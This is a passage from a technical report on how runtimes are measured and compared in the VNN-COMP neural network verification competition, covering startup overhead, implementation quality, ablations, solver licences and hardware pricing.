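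Anyone who reuses the published runtimes needs to know whether the overhead has already been subtracted. The 2021 scoring script subtracted it, so the script's output contains corrected times, while each tool's results files contain raw ones. For the later years, the old sentence suggests corrected times and the newer one suggests raw times. Anyone using runtimes from those years should first check the tool's shortest run. If it is close to the tool's published overhead, the times are raw. If it is close to zero, the overhead has already been subtracted and should not be subtracted again.

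Errors in the overhead matter much less under the newer rules. In 2021, the error in ERAN's overhead could deprive it of a bonus on any instance that it solved quickly. If the same error recurred on a benchmark with a 20-second limit, ERAN would have 16.6 seconds instead of 20 and would lose only the instances that it solves in the last 3.4 seconds. With a five-minute limit, it would lose about 1% of its time.

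### Alternatives to a single minimum

The 2021 fix, which uses a separate overhead for each mode, is easy to apply if the organisers know which mode a tool used on which benchmark. The organisers could also run each network in a benchmark with a trivial property and subtract that runtime, which would remove the time for loading, converting and compiling that network as well. ACAS Xu has 186 instances and would need 45 extra runs per tool, an increase of about a quarter. This correction would still miss the time spent loading libraries that a tool needs only for hard properties. It would also subtract useful work if a tool computes bounds before it looks at the property.

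A tool could also record for itself when it starts importing libraries, when it has loaded the network and when it begins to search. This would give exact figures for every run instead of an estimate. But each team would have to decide where search begins, and one could reasonably count the first bound computation as search while another counted it as preparation. The organisers would also have to trust times reported by the competitors. These times help explain a total measured from outside, but they are too easy to manipulate to decide a ranking on their own.

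With a warm process, the organisers would start the tool and wait until it reports that it is ready before handing over the instance and starting the clock. They would not have to estimate the startup time, because it would not be measured. The measured time could still include compilation or a late import triggered by the first instance. If the process stays open for further instances, unreleased memory or stored results from earlier ones can affect later ones. The organisers could avoid this by starting a new process for each instance, but startup would then take as much machine time as it does now. Every team's tool would also have to signal readiness in the same way.

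Brix and colleagues proposed a batch mode that would give a tool many properties at once, so that it would start up and prepare the network only once. This mode comes closest to the situation that Müller and colleagues use to justify subtracting startup time. The 2026 competition still ran every instance separately.

Some tools already support batch runs. α,β-CROWN can run all properties of a benchmark from one configuration file. NeVer2's *Command-line interface* describes one program for single instances and another for lists of them. The second applies its time limit to each run, so a batch can have the same limits as separate runs.

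Brix and colleagues would replace the time limits for individual instances with one limit for the whole benchmark. A tool now loses nothing by working on a hopeless instance until its time runs out, but under a shared limit it would benefit from giving up early. For example, if a benchmark has 100 instances and a six-hour limit, a tool that abandons 20 hopeless instances after 10 seconds each, instead of 3.6 minutes, gains 69 minutes for the others. Users with many properties to verify would value a tool that can do this, but the results would then depend on how well a tool schedules its work as well as on how well it proves properties.

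Tools in batch mode could also reuse parts of earlier proofs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes a version of Marabou that stores conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states it has already ruled out. A logic solver then uses these conflicts to discard subproblems early in related queries. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on tasks such as finding the largest change to an input that a network tolerates. The queries in such a task are very similar because they all test the same input with larger or smaller changes. VNN-COMP's instances often concern different images, so tools would probably have less to reuse.

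This reuse helps users, but it makes batch times unsuitable for judging how a tool would perform on one isolated problem. VNN-COMP could copy a compromise from MCC, where a tool must compute each examination (the contest's term for a task) without results from earlier ones but may reuse results between formulas in the same file. A similar rule for neural networks could allow reuse between properties of the same network and forbid it between networks.

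## Programming language and quality of implementation

Subtracting startup from a runtime leaves mostly search time, which depends on the code as well as the algorithm. The programming language is only one factor. α,β-CROWN, which has won every competition since 2021, and SobolBox, which came twelfth out of 13 in 2026, are both written in Python.

### Interpreted loops and compiled libraries

Computing interval bounds for a layer with 250 inputs and 250 outputs involves 62,500 weights. If a Python program loops over them, the interpreter looks up the numbers, checks their types, multiplies them and creates an object for the result, for every weight. If this takes 50 nanoseconds per weight, the layer takes about 3 milliseconds.

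The program can also pass the whole weight matrix to a numerical library in a single call, a technique known as vectorisation. The call, including the compiled arithmetic, might take 15 microseconds. The algorithm and the language are the same in both versions, but the second is about 200 times faster. Differences of this size occur in practice. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, replacing the compiled distance function with the same function in plain Python made execution about 500 times slower.

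Verifiers that rely on solvers also do much of their work outside Python. ERAN's analyser is a Python program, but according to Bak and colleagues it uses the library ELINA for its numerical abstractions and Gurobi for linear and mixed-integer programs. The language of the calling program does not affect how long Gurobi takes to solve a problem.

How much a rewrite could help depends on the share of the runtime that interpreted code takes up. If this share is $f$ and the rewrite makes that code $s$ times faster, then

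$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = (1-f) + \frac{f}{s}.$$

If $f$ is 5%, even an infinitely fast replacement saves only 5% of the runtime. If $f$ is 90% and $s$ is 50, the whole program runs 8.5 times as fast. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, can measure $f$, so there is no need to guess from the language whether a verifier is at a disadvantage.

### Batches, processes and memory

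Every call from Python to a GPU library takes some microseconds before any arithmetic begins. A verifier that bounds one subproblem at a time pays this cost for each of them, but it can also put many subproblems into a batch and bound them together. Suppose that bounding takes 200 calls at 10 microseconds each, plus 2 microseconds of arithmetic per subproblem. With $B$ subproblems in a batch, the time per subproblem in microseconds is

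$$c = \frac{2000}{B} + 2.$$

A C++ version of the same program might take only $400/B + 2$ microseconds per subproblem, where $B$ is the batch size. It would be five times faster with one subproblem per batch, 1.7 times faster with batches of 1,000, and 8% faster with batches of 10,000.

α,β-CROWN shows how far batching can take a Python program. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists 142 million subproblems and a time of 115 seconds for the tool on lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers. The page doesn't specify whether these figures are totals or averages over the 40 properties. Even if the time is an average and the count a total, the tool handled about 30,000 subproblems per second, far too many for Python to bound one by one.

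Tools in other languages can do the same. CORA, which is a MATLAB program, processes all its operations in batches on the GPU.

Large batches need a lot of memory. The networks in the CORA benchmark have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each ReLU, at 4 bytes per number, takes 14 kilobytes per subproblem. A million open subproblems therefore fill 14 of the 24 gigabytes on the competition's current graphics card. If the subproblems don't all fit, the tool has to copy some to main memory and back, or use smaller batches. Agate's developer reduced the batch size for benchmarks with large models.

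Batching can also change the search. A tool that splits 1,000 subproblems at once does some work that a one-at-a-time search would have skipped, for example because the next subproblem contained a counterexample. The number of subproblems therefore depends partly on the implementation.

Python is at a disadvantage when a search runs on many processor cores. The standard interpreter executes only one thread of Python code at a time, so Python tools usually start several processes. Each process loads its own libraries, and the tool has to copy subproblems between processes, whereas threads in a C++ program can share one list of subproblems in memory. The copying hardly matters in a ten-minute search, but in a half-second search it may take more time than the extra cores save.

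### The same algorithm at different speeds

*The (black) art of runtime evaluation: Are we comparing algorithms or implementations?* (Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek, 2016) measures how much the code alone can change the runtime of data mining algorithms. It compares standard algorithms in ELKI, a Java framework for clustering and outlier detection, with other implementations.

In their own test, ELKI's developers ran the same algorithms in successive versions of ELKI and in Weka, another Java program. All runs used a single thread on the same type of processor and a data set of 110,250 images, each described by eight numbers. The algorithms included DBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together; the local outlier factor (LOF), which scores how isolated a point is; and k-means, which divides the points into a fixed number of groups.

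| Seconds | ELKI 0.2 | ELKI 0.6.0 | ELKI 0.6.5 | Weka 3.7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 2,368 | 478 | 443 | 5,090 |
| LOF | 2,189 | 545 | 443 | 2,612 |
| k-means | 126 | 77 | 87 | 372 |
| DBSCAN with an index | 303 | 35 | 34 | – |

DBSCAN ran more than five times faster in ELKI 0.6.5 than in 0.2, although the language and the algorithm stayed the same. The developers attribute the big improvement in version 0.4 to removing code that made Java wrap plain numbers in objects. Later versions gained speed from better data structures and from code written for the most common distance function. The small slowdown in k-means at the end is within the random variation between runs.

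Weka took more than ten times as long as ELKI 0.6.0 to run DBSCAN, although both are written in Java. Weka's DBSCAN later ran eight times faster after its developers removed unnecessary safety checks. The largest difference ELKI's developers found was a factor of 280, between LOF in ELKI and LOF in an R package. They concluded that implementation alone can explain a difference of two orders of magnitude.

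Some of the differences in these tests come from the algorithms. The index in the last row is a tree structure that finds nearby points without comparing every pair, and it made DBSCAN 13 times faster in version 0.6.5. For single-link clustering, ELKI's algorithm takes quadratic time in the number of points, while the versions in Weka and R take cubic time. A table that listed all three as "single-link clustering" would not show this difference. The label "branch and bound" is even less specific, since two verifiers that use it may differ in both their bounds and their splitting rule.

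Slow code reduces how deep a branch-and-bound verifier can search within a time limit. If each split doubles the number of cases, a program that is 10 times slower completes about three fewer levels of splits in the same time, and one that is 280 times slower completes about eight fewer. On an easy instance that both programs solve quickly, search times still differ by the full factor of 10 or 280. Runtime ratios are therefore more sensitive to code quality than the number of solved instances is, unless many instances lie close to the time limit.

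### Reimplementing methods in one language

ELKI's developers recommend implementing all compared methods in the same language, with the same data structures and level of optimisation. According to the project's short description, *ELKI*, this is because comparing code by different authors measures how well each author programs.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Changliu Liu and colleagues, comes with a Julia library that reimplements published verification methods. Because all the methods in the library use the same network format, linear algebra and compiler, differences in runtime are easier to trace to the methods themselves.

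The main objection is that a library written for teaching may handicap some methods, because its code is meant to be easy to understand and the fastest version of an algorithm is rarely the clearest. *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* lists ten principles for experiments on algorithms, including comparability and reasonably efficient implementations. A teaching library does well on comparability but may fall short on efficiency.

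A simple implementation slows some methods more than others, which makes runtime comparisons less fair. Plain interval bounds take only a few matrix products per layer, so a simple implementation is already close to the best one. A method that solves thousands of nearly identical linear programs depends on the solver starting from the previous solution, and a simple implementation may start from scratch each time. Branch and bound with linear bounds runs much faster when batched on a GPU. In a plain single-threaded library, interval bounds would therefore look better relative to these methods than they do in practice.

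NV.jl, the Julia toolbox that entered the 2021 competition, ran without a GPU or an external solver. All three tools that used a GPU that year finished in the top four. NV.jl's results are therefore weak evidence about the methods it implements.

Researchers can test a reimplementation against the original tool on a few instances. If both examine about the same number of subproblems, the reimplementation probably follows the same algorithm. If it nevertheless takes 50 times as long per subproblem, it is too slow to represent the method in a runtime comparison, although its subproblem counts may still be useful.

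### n2v and NNV

n2v and NNV look like a natural experiment on programming languages, since the same group wrote one in Python and the other in MATLAB. Both can represent the possible values in a layer as star sets, which are regions described by linear constraints. In 2026 they ran on the same type of machine, and Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

| | NNV (MATLAB) | n2v (Python) |
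|---|---|---|
| Score | 1,149.5 | 984.5 |
| Properties proved | 1,028 | 632 |
| Violations found | 963 | 1,045 |
| Total solved | 1,991 | 1,677 |

NNV was much better at proving properties, while n2v found somewhat more violations. NNV solved more instances on ACAS Xu (95.2% against 63.4%), but n2v solved more on the CORA benchmark (80.6% against 57.8%).

The two tools differ in much more than language. To find counterexamples, NNV tries random inputs, while n2v uses projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient towards a violation and usually works much better when the network has many inputs. This could explain why n2v found 82 more violations, and the group could have added the same attack to NNV in MATLAB.

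For proofs, NNV's team chose a sequence of methods for each benchmark, from rough approximations to exact analysis. NNV had also competed for several years, while n2v was entering for the first time. n2v is built around PyTorch and solves its linear programs in batches with the free solver HiGHS. NNV runs almost entirely on the CPU.

The programming language may still have had some effect. ACAS Xu networks have only 300 ReLUs, so a verifier that splits a lot performs many small operations, and Python's overhead per call adds up. The CORA benchmark has larger matrices, on which PyTorch loses less time to overhead. These differences in overhead would also put NNV ahead on ACAS Xu and n2v ahead on the CORA benchmark. The scores fit both explanations, so it is unclear from them whether the language or the methods made the difference.

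The Vanderbilt group is better placed than most to measure how much of the runtime difference between the two tools comes from implementation. It could turn off the counterexample search in both and run the exact star-set analysis on the same ACAS Xu instances. If both tools produced the same number of star sets, the remaining difference in time would come from the code, the libraries and the LP solver. Using the same LP solver in both tools would then rule out the solver as a cause.

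### Vibecheck and cheap reimplementation

Vibecheck came close to winning the 2026 competition after two months of development. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, mostly used the model Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points and solved 3,108 instances, while α,β-CROWN, which builds on a series of research papers, scored 2,344.0 points and solved 3,164 instances.

Most of the techniques in Vibecheck are well known. It combines bound propagation, star sets, a MILP solver and the same kind of optimised linear bounds as α,β-CROWN. Its developers describe only the GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The result may be because the published methods were already strong enough and the hard part was programming them well, or because the new solver made a large contribution. The competition results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

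Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, which solved 1,378 instances in the same year. Vibecheck solved 1,730 more, but the difference can't all be credited to better code either, because Vibecheck uses a GPU, combines more methods and took part in 25 benchmarks, compared with 13 for nnenum.

Coding agents make reimplementing a competitor's method much less work. Researchers have usually compared their program with the competitor's published code, because rewriting it would have taken months. If a rewrite takes days or weeks, they can put both methods into one program with the same parser, libraries and GPU code.

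Willison (2025) describes an example of such rewrites from outside verification. Several programmers used coding agents to write HTML5 parsers, programs that read web pages, in different languages and checked them against the same test suite. One of the programmers then timed some of the parsers. The Python version took 4,189 milliseconds, the Swift version 1,313 and the JavaScript version 1,035. An established Rust parser, html5ever, took 303.

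Python was slowest, as expected for a program that handles text piece by piece, but Swift, a compiled language, was slower than JavaScript. One program per language is not enough to rank languages, because another Swift version might have been twice as fast. If programs were easy to reimplement, several independent versions of each could be compared, and the spread in their runtimes would show how much of a difference is due to chance and programming effort.

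A comparison can still be unfair when code is easy to produce. A team could let an agent optimise its own method for two months and spend an afternoon on the competing one. The comparison would then have the same bias as before, even with all the code in one language. A fairer procedure would give each method the same agent, computing budget and tests, and the team would publish how much it spent on each.

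Reimplementations also have to be correct. A bug that makes a verifier "prove" a false property is hard to notice because developers often have no known answer to check against, as they would with a parser. The SAT ReLU benchmark helps because its 100 instances encode logical formulas with known answers.

A single bug, introduced at the last minute in the code that processed Agate's counterexamples, made them invalid, so the tool received 955 incorrect results and a total score of 0. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track.

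### Isolating an algorithm's effect

The cleanest way to measure what an algorithm contributes is an ablation, in which researchers switch off one component of a program and keep everything else the same, including the language, libraries, parser and hardware.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN comes close to isolating the effect of the algorithm, because both use auto_LiRPA but SuperSimple never branches. In 2026, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. This suggests that branch and bound and α,β-CROWN's other additions matter mostly for proofs. But SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results for fewer benchmarks, so not all of the difference comes from the algorithm. Running α,β-CROWN on its usual machine with branching turned off would give a better estimate of how much branching helps.

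An extension of α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify comes with a proper ablation. It uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a subproblem's input region that no longer need checking. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on cartpole* gives times and subproblem counts with and without clipping for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Together with the lsnc figures from Wizwand, the results are:

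| Benchmark | Clipping | Seconds | Subproblems in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | none | 1,602 | 54.3 |
| cartpole | relaxed | 484 | 16.5 |
| cartpole | complete | 142 | 2.4 |
| lsnc | none | 115.3 | 142.3 |
| lsnc | relaxed | 99.1 | 92.4 |
| lsnc | complete | 84.3 | 5.3 |

On cartpole, relaxed clipping reduced both the time and the number of subproblems by a factor of 3.3, so the time per subproblem stayed about the same. Compared with no clipping, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 22 but the time by only a factor of 11, so each subproblem took about twice as long.

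On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 27 but the runtime by a factor of only 1.4. The average time per subproblem was therefore about 20 times as long as before. Some of that increase may be time that doesn't depend on the number of subproblems. Another variant, which added reordering to relaxed clipping, cut the number of subproblems from 92.4 million to 66.4 million but saved only 0.7 seconds.

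Papers should report both subproblem counts and runtimes. Clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc, but readers who saw only the counts would greatly overestimate its benefit. The counts are still useful because they show that a faster clipping step might bring a much larger speed-up, which readers could not tell from the runtimes alone.

Subproblem counts do not depend directly on machine speed, but they are hard to compare between verifiers. One tool may bound a subproblem with a single pass through the network, while another improves its bounds over dozens of passes or solves a linear program. The second tool will usually need fewer subproblems but more time for each. A tool that never branches has no subproblems to count. The lsnc results also include a time for PyRAT but no subproblem count.

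Counting bound computations, meaning passes through the network, gives a more comparable unit than counting subproblems. If a tool optimises the bounds of one subproblem over 50 passes, those passes count as 50 computations. But a pass that propagates linear functions takes more arithmetic than one that propagates intervals, and the count leaves out solver calls and memory copying. It also doesn't distinguish passes run one after another from passes run together on a GPU, which may finish hundreds of times sooner.

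Subproblem counts can also mislead when a tool reaches the time limit. If two versions of the same algorithm both fail on an instance, the faster program examines more subproblems before time runs out, which makes it look less efficient. Counts should therefore cover only instances that both versions solved, with the number of unsolved instances listed separately. On parallel machines, counts should come from several runs, because the order in which subproblems finish can change which ones the tool splits next.

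## External solvers and their licences

Some verifiers spend much of their search time in an external LP or MILP solver. The fastest solvers are commercial, and their licences determine who may use them and on which machines. A difference in runtime between two verifiers may therefore come partly from their solvers.

### Where solver time enters a runtime

A verifier that turns the whole problem into a MILP first builds the model, which includes computing bounds for every ReLU, and then passes the model to the solver. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) describes these two steps for one such tool, which can compute the bounds with intervals or with LPs. LPs made the first step slower but the second easier, because they proved that more ReLU inputs stay on one side of zero, and those ReLUs need no integer variable.

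A slow solver can delay both steps. The networks in the CORA benchmark have 1,750 ReLUs, so computing a lower and an upper bound for each ReLU takes up to 3,500 LPs. At 5 milliseconds per LP, solving all 3,500 in sequence takes 17.5 seconds, which is within the benchmark's average time limit of 30 seconds. A solver eight times slower would need 140 seconds, and the tool would time out before it had finished building its model.

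Branch-and-bound tools may solve an LP for every subproblem. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, ran such a search with Gurobi on six processor cores. On three networks, it averaged between about 850 and 7,000 subproblems per property, at roughly 0.2 to 0.9 seconds each. They also ran the search with their own GPU bounding algorithm instead of Gurobi, but this changes both the solver and the processor, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

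Other tools call a solver only when their other methods have failed. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that checks whether changing a few pixels can alter a classification. The verifier splits the problem by which pixels change and leaves the last unsettled cases to a MILP solver.

As with interpreted code, the effect of a slow solver depends on its share of the runtime. Replacing a solver with one that takes eight times as long for the same calls would multiply the total runtime by 1.35 for a tool that spent 5% of its time in the original solver, and by 7.3 for a tool that spent 90% there.

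This calculation assumes that the slower solver eventually returns the same answers, but many tools don't wait for them. In 2021, α,β-CROWN used Gurobi to compute the tightest possible bounds for as many ReLUs as time allowed, and bounded the rest on the GPU. With a slower solver, fewer ReLUs would get the tightest bounds, so the search would probably need more subproblems. Solver speed can therefore change the number of subproblems as well as the time for each.

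### Which verifiers use which solver

The next table combines the tool descriptions from several years of VNN-COMP. Gurobi, Xpress and CPLEX are commercial, while GLPK and HiGHS are free and open source.

| Verifier | Solver or licensed software | Use |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi; in 2022 also CPLEX | certain benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | Gurobi | LPs |
| Vibecheck, Bright | Gurobi | MILPs |
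| ERAN, MN-BaB, Venus | Gurobi | MILPs, in ERAN also LPs |
| Marabou | Gurobi | MILPs in 2021, optional in 2022 |
| ACT | Gurobi | optional |
| VeriNet | Xpress | licence needed only for large networks |
| nnenum | GLPK | LPs, with Gurobi as an option |
| n2v | HiGHS | LPs, solved in batches |
| NNV, CORA | MATLAB | the whole program runs in it |

nnenum's developers added the Gurobi option in 2023, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). NNV and CORA need a licence for a different reason from the others, since MATLAB is the environment they run in. But it can also supply the solver, and Bak and colleagues listed MATLAB as NNV's external solver in 2021.

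In 2026, the seven highest-placed tools all needed licensed software. Four needed Gurobi, two needed MATLAB, and PyRAT itself requires a licence from CEA. The best tool that ran entirely on free software was n2v, in eighth place. These placings are only weak evidence that commercial solvers help tools win competitions, because α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for some benchmarks and CORA runs most of its computation in batches on the GPU.

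### How much faster commercial solvers are

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has published benchmarks of optimisation software since the 1990s. Each solver's score is its average runtime relative to that of the fastest solver, so a solver with a score of 8 took about eight times as long. The figures below come from Mittelmann's talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, extended in March 2026) and from two pages that reuse the benchmark results, *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) and *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*. SCIP and CBC are open-source MILP solvers, and COPT is a commercial one.

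| Test | Solver with score 1 | HiGHS | SCIP | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General MILPs, 2023 | Gurobi | 8.8 | 10.9 | 16.3 |
| Infeasible MILPs, December 2023 | Gurobi | 7.8 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| General MILPs, 2025–26 | COPT | 7.4 | 9.9 | – |
| Infeasible MILPs, December 2025 | COPT | 8.3 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

The tests on infeasible MILPs are the most relevant to proofs, because a MILP verifier proves a property by showing that the constraints on a counterexample have no solution.

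The gap is larger for LPs. In December 2025, HiGHS took 18 times as long as COPT to find the kind of optimal solution that the simplex method returns, and the open-source solver CLP took 27 times as long.

These averages probably understate the gap on hard problems. In the 2023 test of general MILPs, Gurobi solved 227 of 240 instances within two hours, and HiGHS solved 159. If the averages count unsolved instances at the time limit, they omit whatever further time HiGHS would have needed.

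The averages also come from problems in planning, logistics and similar fields, some with more than a million constraints, whereas a verifier may solve thousands of small LPs that differ in one bound. The ranking of the solvers depends on the type of problem. CLP was more than twice as fast as HiGHS on LPs that model flows through transport-like networks, but slower on the general LPs.

A commercially licensed solver can still be slow. MATLAB's own MILP solver scored 44.5 on the infeasible instances of 2023, the slowest result in the table. It solved 16 of them, while HiGHS solved 26. MATLAB has since made HiGHS its default for LPs and MILPs, so the solver NNV uses may have changed with its MATLAB version.

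A one-year difference between solver versions matters less, at least for LPs. Gurobi (2024) reported that version 12.0 was 2.2% faster than 11.0 with one LP method and 4.4% faster with another. Open solvers may now be changing faster. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the mipfeas benchmark* (2026) covers a HiGHS version from September whose parallel search makes better use of the test machine's 24 cores. Authors should therefore report the solver's version as well as its name.

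### The same verifier with two solvers

General benchmarks can't show how much a particular verifier depends on its solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake tested this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) by running their MILP verifier with three solvers on the same digit classifier. The verifier tries to determine what share of images an attacker can get misclassified, but it can give only a range if it runs out of time on some images.

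| Method | Mean time in seconds | Share of images open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with Gurobi | 3.52 | 4.38% |
| Verifier with CBC | 18.92 | 4.30–4.82% |
| Verifier with GLPK | 35.78 | 3.50–7.30% |
| Best earlier methods | – | 4.11–5.82% |

CBC made the verifier 5.4 times slower and GLPK 10 times slower. Some of the slowdown may be due to parallelism, since the machine had eight virtual cores and GLPK uses only one. The test is also old and did not include HiGHS.

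The last column matters more than the times. With Gurobi or CBC, the verifier gave a narrower range than the best earlier methods, so its advantage didn't depend on a commercial solver. With GLPK it gave a wider range, so someone who had tested it only with GLPK would have concluded that it was worse than those methods.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) compares Gurobi and HiGHS on optimisation problems that use the same kind of MILP. It tests ways of removing weights from a network so that the solver finishes sooner. HiGHS fell further behind Gurobi as the networks grew. At 200,000 parameters, several configurations that Gurobi solved well within the time limit took nearly the full limit with HiGHS. But the preferred pruning technique was the same with both solvers for every network size and shape.

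In both studies, the solver had a large effect on runtimes and a smaller one on which method performed best. However, all the pruning techniques used the same solver for the same kind of problem, so a slower solver delayed all of them. In a comparison between a verifier that relies on Gurobi and one that only propagates bounds, a slower solver would delay only the first.

### What licences restrict

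Commercial solvers usually come in a free version for small models. Gurobi's free version has long been limited to 2,000 variables and 2,000 linear constraints. With the MILP encoding from the first section, an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs needs about 900 variables and 1,200 constraints, so it fits. A network from the CORA benchmark needs more than 5,000 variables. Someone without a full licence could therefore reproduce a MILP verifier's results on ACAS Xu but not on the CORA benchmark, even with a faster machine. A similar limit is probably why VeriNet needs an Xpress licence only for large networks.

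A licence failure may be hard to notice. If a verifier catches the error and continues with a weaker method, it still returns answers, but fewer of them or more slowly, and readers would blame the algorithm.

Many licences are valid only on one machine, identified by its hardware. This causes problems on rented servers, where each new machine is identified as a different one, and in containers. VNN-COMP's published evaluation platform runs tools in a container, so anyone who wants to rerun a submission that needs Gurobi first needs a licence that works there. Container licences often require a connection to the vendor's server, which adds to startup time and can make a run fail when the network is down.

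A licence may also limit the number of cores or simultaneous sessions. Such a limit would hurt verifiers that start many solver processes at once far more than those that make a single call.

Academic researchers can often get a full licence for free, but only for research and teaching. PeregriNN's team, for example, listed a Gurobi academic licence in 2022. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer who wanted the same runtimes would have to buy a commercial licence. VNN-COMP gives all teams machines at similar hourly prices but doesn't count the price of solver licences.

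Some software licences forbid users to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after a database researcher whose tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. If a vendor enforced such a clause against unfavourable results, most of the published results would be favourable. Terms vary by vendor and version, so researchers should read the licence for their own copy before publishing a comparison that names the solver.

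### Vendors withdraw from public benchmarks

Solver vendors have also had their results removed from public comparisons. According to Mittelmann, the owner of Xpress asked for this after a comparison with CPLEX in 2007, and a new owner, FICO, asked for Xpress to be included again in 2010.

The larger break came in 2018, when Gurobi advertised at a conference that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. It attributed these figures to Mittelmann's benchmark but had used only 99 of the 240 instances. Gurobi apologised at the same conference. IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress respectively, then had their results removed from all of Mittelmann's benchmarks, and Mittelmann left out Gurobi's as well. Before the conference, CPLEX had appeared in 15 of the 22 benchmarks, and Gurobi and Xpress in 13 each.

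Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi later returned but withdrew again in August 2024, and that the commercial solver MindOpt withdrew in December. Gurobi's stated reasons were that many of the test sets were too small and that the administrators lacked the resources to validate solutions thoroughly and to detect solvers tuned to the tests. These objections are reasonable, but the withdrawals leave users with even less independent evidence.

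Mittelmann's current tables leave out Gurobi, the solver that verifiers use most. The tables' latest Gurobi figures are from 2023, and COPT is only a rough substitute. One newer test of how quickly solvers find good solutions to MILPs includes a "virtual mean commercial solver", an average of unnamed products. HiGHS scored 4.3 relative to it. This score may be relevant to searching for counterexamples, but it can't be used to correct the runtime of a verifier that calls Gurobi.

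### Licences in VNN-COMP

In 2021, licences made it harder to automate the competition. Bak and colleagues wanted to let teams choose from more types of machine, but this would have meant installing licence files on each machine. They suggested that tool authors, rather than the organisers, could provide the Gurobi licences. Müller and colleagues made this a rule in 2022 by requiring each team's installation scripts to obtain any licences automatically. The rule still applied in 2026.

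Readers can have trouble finding out which solver a tool used. The summary table by Ladner and colleagues has a column for the external licences each tool requires. That column is empty for Vibecheck and Bright, although both teams name Gurobi in their own descriptions in the same report. A reader who relied on the table would think that Vibecheck, which came second, used no commercial software.

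The column is also empty for nnenum, for which Gurobi is optional. This would fit the column's definition, but it is inconsistent with the entry for ACT, which lists Gurobi as optional. In 2022 the table had the opposite error, listing Gurobi for Marabou although Marabou's team wrote that the tool needed no licence and could use Gurobi to run faster.

A correct entry may still omit which benchmarks need a commercial solver. In 2021 and 2022, α,β-CROWN's team named each benchmark for which the tool needed one. The tool's description in Kaulen and colleagues and in the 2026 report states only that "certain benchmarks" require Gurobi, so readers can no longer tell from it which of the tool's results depend on a commercial solver. Each team could list the solver, version and licence type for each benchmark in a few minutes.

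### Part of the tool or a constant

One view is that the solver is part of the tool, because users install the two together and developers design their methods around what a solver does well. Venus, for example, adds its own constraints while Gurobi is searching. A solver that doesn't allow this would disable part of Venus's algorithm, so giving every tool the same free solver would not treat them equally. Verifiers also depend on PyTorch and GPU libraries, and nobody asks teams to replace those.

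The opposite view is that the solver is an input to the experiment, like the processor, and should be the same for all methods. The pruning study met this condition, since all its techniques ran with Gurobi in one comparison and with HiGHS in another.

A ranking of tools can fairly let each tool use its own solver, provided that the ranking shows which ones need a licence. For a claim about an algorithm, it is better to use the same solver throughout. If a paper runs its new splitting rule with Gurobi and an older rule with GLPK, a tenfold speed-up could come entirely from the solver.

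Researchers who can't give all tools the same solver can still run their own tool twice, once with its usual solver and once with an open one. Both runs should use the same instances, machine, time limits and number of solver threads. The researchers should report how many instances each run solved, how many subproblems it needed and how much time it spent in the solver. They should also choose reasonable settings for the open solver, since settings refined over years for Gurobi may not suit HiGHS.

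Suppose verifier A takes 40 seconds with Gurobi and verifier B takes 90 seconds without any solver. If A takes 60 seconds with HiGHS, it is faster than B even without a commercial licence. If A takes 200 seconds with HiGHS, it is the better choice only for people who have Gurobi, and the original comparison is poor evidence that A's algorithm is better.

nnenum, Marabou and ACT already treat Gurobi as optional, so their developers could make such a comparison without writing much new code. For other tools, supporting a second solver may take weeks. They can first measure the share of time that goes to the solver. If it is 3%, a solver that takes eight times as long for the same calls adds only 21% to the runtime, and a second run is hardly worth the effort unless the tool cuts its solver calls short.

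## Processors, graphics cards and number precision

The same verifier with the same solver can take very different times on different machines. Teams in VNN-COMP choose from machines that all cost around three dollars an hour to rent.

### The equal-price rule

Ladner and colleagues list three machines for 2026. Amazon counts processors in threads, two of which usually share a physical core.

| Machine | Processor threads | Memory | Graphics card | Tools in 2026 |
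|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |

When the hardware costs the same, users can see from the results which tool performs best on a given budget. The organisers also don't have to decide how many processor cores a graphics card is worth, because they can rely on Amazon's prices.

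Those prices can change for reasons unrelated to verification. If Amazon halved the price of its GPU machines, GPU tools could move to a machine twice as large, and some might overtake CPU tools without any change to their code. A laboratory that already owns a graphics card also has different costs. Machines with equal prices can also use different generations of hardware. The list includes both Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, and its A10G, released in 2021.

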